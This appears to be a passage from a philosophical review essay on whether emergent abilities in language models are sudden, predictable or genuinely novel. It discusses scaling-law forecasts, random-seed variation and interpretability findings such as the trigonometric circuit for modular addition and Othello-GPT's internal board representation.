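If $S$ is 4% of $c$, the model goes from storing no biographies to storing all of them as its capacity grows by 4%. Gu and colleagues say that the best allocation can change discontinuously, but in this simplified version the change is only very steep. The argument also assumes that training finds the best allocation, which real training may not do. Still, the experiments are good evidence of steep rises across model sizes under a continuous metric, at least for small models and invented facts.

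### Sudden changes during training

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes during the training of a single small model, a network with 3.6 million parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it five times and sampled text along the way. The loss curves looked smooth, but around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text) several measures of the sampled text changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

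Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for events that happen independently at a constant rate. During training, the ratio for correct words fell below 1, while the ratio for misspelled words rose towards 1 from below. Hong and Hong see this as a reorganisation of the model's language.

A simpler explanation of the ratios may be that more words were correct. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others, the mean count is $21q$ and the variance is $21q(1-q)$, so the ratio of variance to mean is $1-q$. For misspelled words it is $q$. As $q$ rises, the first ratio falls from near 1 and the second rises towards 1, which matches the reported pattern. A word also counts as correct only if every letter is right, so these measures still include the usual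 all-or-nothing threshold. The study is therefore weak evidence for a sudden change in the model.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided that problem by tracking the probability of a single correct token. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with public copies saved throughout training. Each size had ten versions with different random starting weights. In one test the model saw a sequence ending in 9, then the same sequence again without its last item, and had to predict the 9.

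The probability of the 9 stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step run, so the rise took less than 1% of training. The formula for getting a whole answer right cannot explain the jump, because the answer is one token long.

Probability can still hide early progress. An increase from 0.001 to 0.01 is almost invisible on an ordinary graph, but it lowers the loss on that token by 2.3, as much as an increase from 0.1 to 1 does. A graph of the loss would be a fairer test, and Baherwani and colleagues provide one for a simpler problem. They trained a small network to compute 16 output bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. The total loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when the network learned individual output bits.

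With only 16 things to learn, the total loss falls in visible steps. Ordinary text involves far more things to learn, and if a model learns them at different times, the steps will be too small to see in the average loss.

### The same model with different random seeds

Most graphs of ability against scale use one trained model per size. But training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the training text are chosen randomly, using a number called the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models from many seeds to see how much difference the seed makes.

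In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this easier, the networks wrote the answers backwards and had markers for the position of each digit. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped at a particular size, while the average score and the share of successful networks rose much more gradually.

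A graph can show a sudden jump even when the chance of success rises gradually with network size. Suppose the chance is 30%, 50% and 70% for three increasing sizes, and a researcher trains one network of each size. There is a 49% chance that the graph will show one clean jump from failure to success, and a 30% chance that a larger network will fail where a smaller one succeeded. In a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a curve with a sharp jump and another produced a curve close to a straight line.

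The networks still fell into two groups when each addition problem was scored by the loss on the answer's worst token, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The split was therefore not an artefact of exact-match scoring. The difference between success and failure was real, even though the odds of success changed gradually.

They found similar splits in language tasks. Training a full-sized model 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or higher. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored at roughly the level of guessing or better.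 The runs also formed two groups when measured by their loss on the answers. A statistical test found that a split this clear would have less than a 0.1% probability if there were only one group.

A score near 0% on a test with four options means the model was not giving valid answers. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the multiple-choice format. The resets also make this a less natural experiment than training from scratch.

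A study of grammar learning gives a clearer example of a jump in the average. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Other sentences in the training text favoured one rule or the other. When the share of these sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Some individual networks still followed the wrong rule and scored 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%. The average jumped because the odds of a network learning each rule changed rapidly.

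One change in the odds did look sudden. In the addition task, successful networks appeared when the number of layers went from two to three. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity for the task. The change can't be a break in the strict sense, since layers come only in whole numbers. Even 200 failures out of 200 would be compatible with a success rate of about 1%. But the change is large for the smallest possible increase in depth, and making a one-layer network wider did not help.

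### From single runs to populations of models

The random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found may explain why the odds that a model has an ability change gradually with size. In their tests, a model acquired an ability suddenly, at an unpredictable point in training, and larger models usually did so earlier. If all models train for the same number of steps, larger ones are more likely to have acquired the ability by the end. The share of finished models with the ability then rises gradually with size, even though each model that has it acquired it in a small fraction of its training.

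This makes it a little surprising that the three models trained by Du and colleagues reached their tipping point at the same loss. A benchmark such as MMLU draws on many pieces of knowledge, so random differences in when a model learns each one may average out. Larger models may also vary less between runs. With only one run per size, the results can't show whether either explanation is right.

Averaging over many models can hide sudden changes. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang examined two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, and found no sharp transition with model size on any of 12 benchmarks. But the models came from many developers, who used different training data. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still be smooth. Sun and Wang also used a statistical method that fits smooth curves,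 which would tend to smooth out any break. Their result is good evidence that these abilities do not appear at the same size in all models, but it provides little evidence about how suddenly any one model acquires them.

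## Must a sudden or unpredicted ability be new in either sense?

Suppose that some abilities appear steeply as models grow, whatever the metric, and that nobody predicted them. It would not follow that they are new in either sense. "Unpredicted" describes a forecast and "sudden" describes a curve, while explanatory and causal novelty concern how a network relates to its parts. A failed forecast or a steep curve would be evidence of novelty only if it were more likely when an ability is novel than when it isn't.

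### Forecasting from models that score zero

Wei and colleagues reasoned that if smaller models lack an ability, nobody can predict it by extrapolating their scores. A curve fitted to models that all score about zero could turn upwards almost anywhere. In one such case, an ordinary fit to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, an American maths competition, but it scored 12%.

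However, a model can improve while its score stays at zero. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks fell even at model sizes where the scores stayed flat. They added that this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got further by making the test easier until small models could score on it. One kind of hint puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another shows the whole solution with some words blanked out. A third kind uses a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution. At each step it adds a multiple of the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the scores from the model under test. A number $H$ sets the strength of the hint, and $H = 0$ is the original test. They then fitted one formula to all the models and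 all the hint levels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\bigl(F,\; \ell + (u-\ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, $F$ is the floor at which the weakest models score, $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and the $\beta$s are constants. Hints and computation enter the formula only through a weighted sum, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If $\beta_1$ were 2 and $\beta_2$ were 4, raising $H$ by 0.5 would change the score as much as multiplying the computation by ten. The scores of small models with strong hints can therefore be used to predict the curve for large models without hints, and setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast.

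The best test of the method used Delphi, a public series of models trained with one recipe at twelve levels of computation, from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs. On the maths problems of GSM8K, every model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs got about 2% or less, and the largest got 25.9%, so within this series the ability fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent. The version with a teacher predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. An ordinary fit to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs reduced its error by only one point. Across all model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

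These were forecasts of models that already existed, and the method needs worked solutions to the test problems and several training runs at each size. With only the original Delphi runs, most of them one per size, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The main comparison leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so it does not measure how often the method would forecast an ability that then does not appear. Even so, the GSM8K result clearly shows that a rise in scores can be predictable even when it follows a flat stretch.

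### Other forecasts, and why some fail

Running a good solution through a small model takes less compute than having the model write one. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) did this with expert solutions and recorded how well each model predicted each token. They combined ten statistics, such as the rank the model gave the expert's token, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for a total of 80 possible measures.

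They first used these measures to rank 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They fitted a combination of the measures on four of the benchmarks and a sample of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

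They also used the first 80,000 training steps of a single model, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, to predict its scores at step 1.4 million, almost 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from computation. But one of the simpler methods was more accurate on five of the ten, and on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the new method was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from computation was almost exact. The ten benchmarks also did not include the hard reasoning tasks on which small models score near zero, so this result has less bearing on emergent abilities than the one from hints.

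Some forecasts may fail because researchers trained the small models badly. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for the loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations, they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly. With 256, it was accurate.

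Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and about a 73% chance with the larger one. Careless tuning could thus make small models look worse than they need to be and exaggerate how much an ability depends on size. (Lourie and colleagues measured this for the loss, so whether it explains any particular emergent ability is a guess.)

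Long extrapolations can be unreliable even with careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the samples gave very different estimates of the loss that remains at any scale. They also warn that loss is a reliable guide to ability only if the training text stays the same.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked instead what score a developer can hope for with a given amount of computation. They used about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked the curve against models released in the next period.

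On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. A curve drawn much too high would also pass that test, since the share can't exceed 100%, but a second measure that penalises high curves was stable too. The forecast was across time, not scale, because the test included only newer models within the range of computation that the older ones covered. Knowing the computation also improved the forecast only modestly. The average error in the share was 2.2 points with the S-shaped curve and 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored computation.

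Hard maths problems were an exception, as newer models kept scoring above the curve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score attainable with 13 billion parameters on these problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. They do not claim that only computation matters, and a better training recipe can clearly make a forecast based on size wrong.

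### Unpredicted by which method?

The maths score of Delphi's largest model is a surprise given an ordinary fit but not given the hinted fit, although the model's weights are the same in both cases. If being unpredicted were itself a kind of novelty, van Adrichem and colleagues would have made the ability less novel by changing the forecast, without changing the model. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted this sort of consequence when they made emergence relative to the theories of the day, but anyone who wants novelty to be a fact about language models can't accept it.

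A failure to predict an ability is only weak evidence that the ability is novel. Scores at the floor, too few training runs, badly chosen settings and later improvements in technique can all make a forecast fail, whether or not the ability is novel.

The forecasts also rely on scaling laws, which infer the behaviour of one network from the scores of others rather than from that network's own parts. A derivation from the parts of Delphi's largest model would start with its 25 billion weights. One such derivation is always available, because anyone can run the model on the maths problems and get its answers one step of arithmetic at a time. That derivation is long, but it would be just as long if a scaling law had predicted the final score perfectly.

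Evidence of causal novelty, meaning a fundamentally new power, would be a network doing something that its weights and arithmetic do not account for. None of these forecasting methods starts from the weights and arithmetic of the network whose score it predicts, so a failed forecast is not evidence of causal novelty.

### Forecasting without explaining, and explaining without forecasting

A falling barometer helps to forecast a storm but does not explain it. The equations for the movement of air explain storms rather well, yet they can't be used to predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If errors doubled every two days, say, they would be about a thousand times larger after 20 days, and halving the initial error would extend useful forecasts by only two days.

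Weather has explanatory novelty relative to the molecules of the air, since meteorologists explain it with pressure, temperature and wind. This novelty doesn't depend on weather being hard to predict. Engineers use much the same variables to explain the steady flow of water through a pipe, which is easy to predict.

Scaling laws are closer to the barometer. The formula with hints has six fitted numbers, none of which explains how a network solves a maths problem. When Patel and colleagues chose a single measure, it was usually one that counts how often the model's first choice of token matches the expert's, with extra weight for rare tokens. They say that their analysis shows where the useful signal lies but does not explain why the method works.

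A fitted law can, however, contain a useful change of variables. In the formula with hints, the part of the score above the floor depends only on the sum $\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H$. Someone who knows that sum can't improve the prediction by learning how much of it came from computation and how much from the hint. This resembles Knox's example of the two masses, where a new variable shows which details don't matter. In practice, the formula fits the data only approximately. For the hints with blanked-out words, it missed the measured scores by 3.1 points on average, while separate curves for each model and hint level missed by 1.8.

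Zhang and colleagues similarly found that three summary variables captured about 95% of the variation in scores across their six benchmarks, and that only one of the three rose clearly with computation.

These summaries may well be explanatory, but they help to explain a pattern of test results across many models. A law that describes a family of models without referring to their internals can't show that any one of those networks is explanatorily novel.

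### New descriptions and sudden changes

Krakauer and colleagues argue that suddenness is not a reliable sign of novelty, because a steep rise in performance need not mean that the system has reorganised itself, and reorganisation can occur without a steep rise.

Their example of novelty without suddenness is a fluid, which physicists describe by bulk quantities such as density. In a thin gas, the number of molecules in a small region fluctuates by roughly the square root of its average, so the density fluctuates by about 10% with 100 molecules, 1% with 10,000 and 0.1% with a million. The bulk description gets steadily better as the number of molecules grows, and no single molecule's arrival turns the collection into a fluid.

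Krakauer and colleagues use an unfinished computer program as their example of suddenness without novelty. A program for adding long numbers might handle one column of digits, including the carry, but lack the loop that moves on to the next column. It gets almost every long sum wrong. Once the programmer writes the loop, it gets every sum right. Krakauer and colleagues say that this kind of discontinuous improvement does not make the increase emergent. This seems right, because anyone who reads the program can see why it failed before and why it works now.

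The finished program arguably has some explanatory novelty, because a description in terms of columns and carries is far more useful than a list of voltages in the computer's circuits. Krakauer and colleagues say that engineered systems have to screen off such details. But the unfinished program already had a description in terms of columns and carries, so the last loop raised the score from nearly zero to 100% without changing the kind of explanation. The loop also gave the computer no new causal power, since the processor carries out the same basic instructions as before.

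Something like the missing loop could occur in a neural network. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a task with $l$ steps, each depending on the last, might need a network with a number of layers at least proportional to $l$. A network one layer short could then fail badly while a slightly deeper one succeeds. The small networks that learned to add long numbers only once they had three layers may be an example. If so, a simple fact about the parts explains the jump, which counts against treating jumps as a sign of novelty.

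Jumps can still be useful to someone looking for novelty. Krakauer and colleagues include abrupt change among the conditions under which scientists often speak of emergence, provided that the new organisation also allows a new description. A steep rise may be a sensible place to start looking inside a network for such a description, but only finding one would establish novelty.

### When only a complete answer will do

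Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring can turn gradual progress into a jump in scores. The obvious reply is that success outside the laboratory is often all-or-nothing too. For example, a program with one missing bracket may not run.

This defence deserves more credit than it sometimes gets. When GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%, a person relying on the model would have got ten times as many correct answers. That is a real difference in what the model brings about, even if the chance of getting each digit right improved smoothly.

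It even supports a claim about causal roles. Suppose a safe opens only for the code 9724, and a model supplies the code. The safe opens regardless of how the model arrived at the code or what font it appears in. If one digit is wrong, the safe stays shut, whether or not the other three are right. The code's complete correctness makes the difference, much as the redness of the target did for Sophie the pigeon. Complete correctness therefore belongs in the middle of the three grades, a distinct causal role without a new power.

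Getting every digit right does not reach the highest grade of causal novelty. Four correct digits in the right order are enough to open the safe, and complete correctness adds no further force. The model also produced each digit by the same sort of arithmetic that produces wrong ones. There isn't much explanatory novelty either, because we need no new concept to see that four correct digits make a correct code.

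How suddenly a model becomes useful also depends on who is using it. Suppose a model writes a working program only once in 100 attempts. It is nearly useless to someone who needs the first attempt to work. But someone who can test each program automatically and ask for another has about a 63% chance of getting a working one within 100 independent attempts. Someone who wants a rough estimate of a building's cost may not need an exactly correct answer. The same gradual improvement in a model can therefore be a sudden gain for one of these people and a slow one for another, so the suddenness can't be a fact about the model alone.

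### Are many abilities really one?

Some abilities that look separate may come from a single, more general one, such as in-context learning. This is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone, and few-shot prompts rely on it. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the false sums 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, then asked for 8 + 3. The model answered 12, which fits the pattern of adding the two numbers and then adding 1.

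In 2024 Lu and colleagues argued that in-context learning accounts for many of the abilities that others had called emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. The exceptions were a quiz about Hinduism, which mainly tests memory, and a grammar test with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that examples in the prompt were essential for the other abilities. They also concluded that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improved performance without producing genuine reasoning.

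Later work extends the claim to models that need no examples. Bonial and colleagues propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to identify which parts of its training are relevant from a plain request, when it would otherwise have needed examples. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with untuned models of the same kind, and suggests that greater scale makes models better at drawing on their training text and does not lead to "emergent" behaviour. This support is not entirely independent, since Tayyar Madabushi also worked on the 2024 study.

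The evidence has some weaknesses. A model given no examples may fail because the prompt doesn't make clear what sort of answer the researcher wants, in which case its score would be a poor measure of its ability. Berti and colleagues also doubt that results from GPT-3 and its contemporaries apply to later models trained extensively in reasoning. Bonial and colleagues limit their claim to models that work with text alone, so it does not cover systems that can run code or use other tools.

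Even if Lu and colleagues are right, the abilities would still be emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, and most of the original tests used examples in the prompt anyway. But there would be fewer things to explain. If most of the abilities in a catalogue of 137 were applications of one general ability to different tasks, the catalogue could hardly contain 137 explanatory novelties, and it might contain one or none.

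Whether there is even one explanatory novelty depends on in-context learning itself, and naming it does not explain it. The simplest cases have a compact description. Bonial and colleagues describe experiments by Olsson and colleagues in which a model read a string of random tokens where token A was followed by token B. When A came up again, the model continued with B. The rule "repeat whatever followed this token last time" predicts the answer without mentioning the particular tokens or the weights. An explanatory novelty needs this kind of description, although a rule about outputs does not show that anything inside the network corresponds to it. The rule also doesn't cover the false sums, where the answer 12 appears nowhere in the prompt.

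In-context learning could also produce sudden abilities while itself improving gradually. Krakauer and colleagues mention the argument that it improves predictably with scale. If many tasks require a model to get several things right from the examples, a small improvement in in-context learning could raise scores on a number of those tasks above baseline at about the same model size. The jumps would then be a poor guide to how many new things had appeared and when.

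### Four combinations

Both sudden and gradual changes can occur with or without explanatory novelty, and examples of all four combinations are easy to find, so we can't infer either property from the other. We can't definitely place GPT-3's three-digit addition in any of the four groups, because its scores don't establish whether the change was sudden or whether it was explanatorily novel.

| | Explanatorily novel | Not explanatorily novel |
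|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Water freezes within a very narrow range of temperature, and physicists describe the vibrations of the resulting crystal with phonons | A program for long addition starts working when the programmer adds the last loop, and its lines explain why |
| **Gradual** | A gas gains molecules, and density and pressure describe it better and better | A wall gets heavier brick by brick, and its weight is the sum of the bricks' weights |

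## Does new structure inside the network explain a new ability?

To find out whether an ability is explanatorily novel, researchers have to look inside the network. For Krakauer and colleagues, that means finding coarse-grained variables that predict what the network does and screen off its weights and activations (the numbers its units produce as they process an input). Researchers have since found such variables in a few small networks. They have also found some in large language models, but these provide much less of an explanation.

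### Five conditions and two sources of order

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation of this sort.
3. Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
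4. Novel bases: the system has an internal "alphabet" of basic patterns, which it combines to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: what the system acquired on one task also works on others.

Krakauer and colleagues use these conditions to reject some popular examples. As a neural network gets larger, its error on test data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. Some people have taken this as a sign of emergence, but the error of ordinary linear regression can follow the same pattern. Krakauer and colleagues are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image-processing network, in which the peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical structure of the weights.

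They also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complicated. Quartz generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a complicated environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training a language model adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous amount of text.

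This makes it harder to infer anything from a language model's behaviour. A model that had learned each regularity in its training text separately could perform very well without any summary variables. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model's ability to produce plausible chess moves is less mysterious if its training text contained thousands of chess games.

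Krakauer and colleagues say that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. That seems too strict a test of explanatory novelty. A structure can have a compact description wherever it came from, though its origin affects how surprising it is. The best-understood example of such a structure comes from a network that researchers trained to do only one task.

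### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, where 20 hours after 100 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

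The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It happened during the training of one network rather than across a range of sizes, so it isn't an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense. But the loss on the test pairs also dropped suddenly, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the sudden rise in accuracy.

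Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as a point on a circle, at an angle of $w_k a$ for the number $a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. It does the same for $b$. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\phi$ is the angle for $b$, it then combines the results using two identities from school trigonometry:

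$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

This gives the point for the sum. If the sum is 113 or more, the point has simply gone round the circle again, so there is no need for a separate step to find the remainder. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

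where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants and $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

Using several frequencies separates the right answer from wrong answers that score almost as high on a single frequency. With only $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 would get a cosine of 0.998, because 8 times 14 is 112, one short of the 113 that make a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer gets a total of about 1.4, while the right one gets 5.

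The evidence that the network works this way is strong. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. If the waves were a by-product of some other method, keeping only the waves should have made the network perform worse.

### What changed before the jump

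Nanda and colleagues used this algorithm to construct two measures of progress. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the network's output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss. The network was memorising the training pairs and did not depend on the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. So the network was increasingly relying on the trigonometric algorithm, even though its test loss did not improve.

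The test loss dropped suddenly only in the third phase, which lasted until about epoch 14,000. Training used weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favoured the algorithm and removed what the network had memorised. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise explains the delay as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

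Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift, but it would be more accurate to say that the algorithm developed gradually and performance on new pairs improved suddenly. Computing their measures requires the key frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have used these measures as a warning the first time this network was trained. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen.

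The network can learn the algorithm without the delay. With enough of the pairs in the training set, the training and test losses fell sharply together. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes an attempt to bypass the long memorisation phase by restricting the network's design to make it less able to memorise.

This ability is not emergent by Bedau's standard, because the formula gives the network's scores without a step-by-step simulation. Adding the two numbers and taking the remainder is an even shorter way to predict its answers, but that would work for any device that adds correctly. The formula describes this particular network, including how it scores the wrong answers and what happens if someone removes a frequency.

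By Knox's standard, the network is a very good example of novelty. Going from separate symbols to waves is a change of variables, like going from the positions of two masses to their sum and difference. Every pair of numbers is a separate case in the original description, but only the sum matters in the new one, so raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1 leaves the scores almost unchanged. The new description is also robust, since the loss increased by only 3% when Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple wave formulas. The new description explains the sudden ability, although explaining its timing also requires the memorised answers and weight decay.

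### Different circuits, one description

Other researchers soon found networks that perform the same task differently. In a circuit that they named the "pizza", the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. By the usual trigonometric identities, the average is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\\[2pt] \sin\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\end{pmatrix}$$

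Its direction still depends on the sum of the two numbers, but its distance from the centre depends on their difference, which has no effect in the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. One network can even contain both circuits. If every network had its own method, the explanation would not be very robust.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number by using its remainders to narrow down the possible answers. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

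A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead responds to a set of numbers that are nearly equivalent at its frequency, and that the answer is where these sets overlap. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They also show that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a much larger modulus needs just a few more.

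This description is more robust than the original one because it applies to both kinds of circuit, but it is less informative about any particular network because it doesn't specify whether the network adds angles or averages points. The better description depends on what one wants to explain. The basic idea seems to apply widely. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned to add numbers presented as images.

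Modular multiplication shows how easily researchers can miss a compact description. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on this task used nearly every frequency, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the algorithm looked complicated because those analyses used a version of the Fourier transform suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

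Replacing each number with an exponent turns multiplication into addition, which a network can do on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, and adding the exponents gives their product, $3^6$, which is 1. (Multiplying directly gives 8, which also leaves a remainder of 1.) The weights were the same under both analyses. Anyone who claims that a network has no compact description, as Bedau's standard requires, therefore has to allow that nobody may have tried the right variables yet.

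### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from the earlier ones. They did not give it the rules or the layout of the board.

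Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict moves in the board game Othello. After training, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. They also trained a version without the games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, this version's first choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

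To test whether the model tracked the board, researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best point in the model. The same type of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a model with random weights, so its accuracy on the trained model came partly from what that model had learned.

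Millière and Buckner point out that a probe can find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the model's top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had not affected its predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

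*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler description of the representation, again by choosing better variables. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read that. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, which explains why linear probes had trouble classifying discs as black or white.

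*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as good evidence that a language model can keep an internal record of a changing situation. But Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the board representation is responsible for the legal moves, which seems too harsh given how well the interventions worked. They also cite a later study that describes the model as a large "bag of heuristics", meaning that it works out the board with many independent rules, each about a small part of it. The evidence for this does not rule out that the model also has one short algorithm.

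The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of the computation. In the first stage, the model works out the board from a list of moves, which may require a large collection of rules with no neat summary. In the second, it works out the legal moves from the board. The board is a useful summary at this stage because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is.

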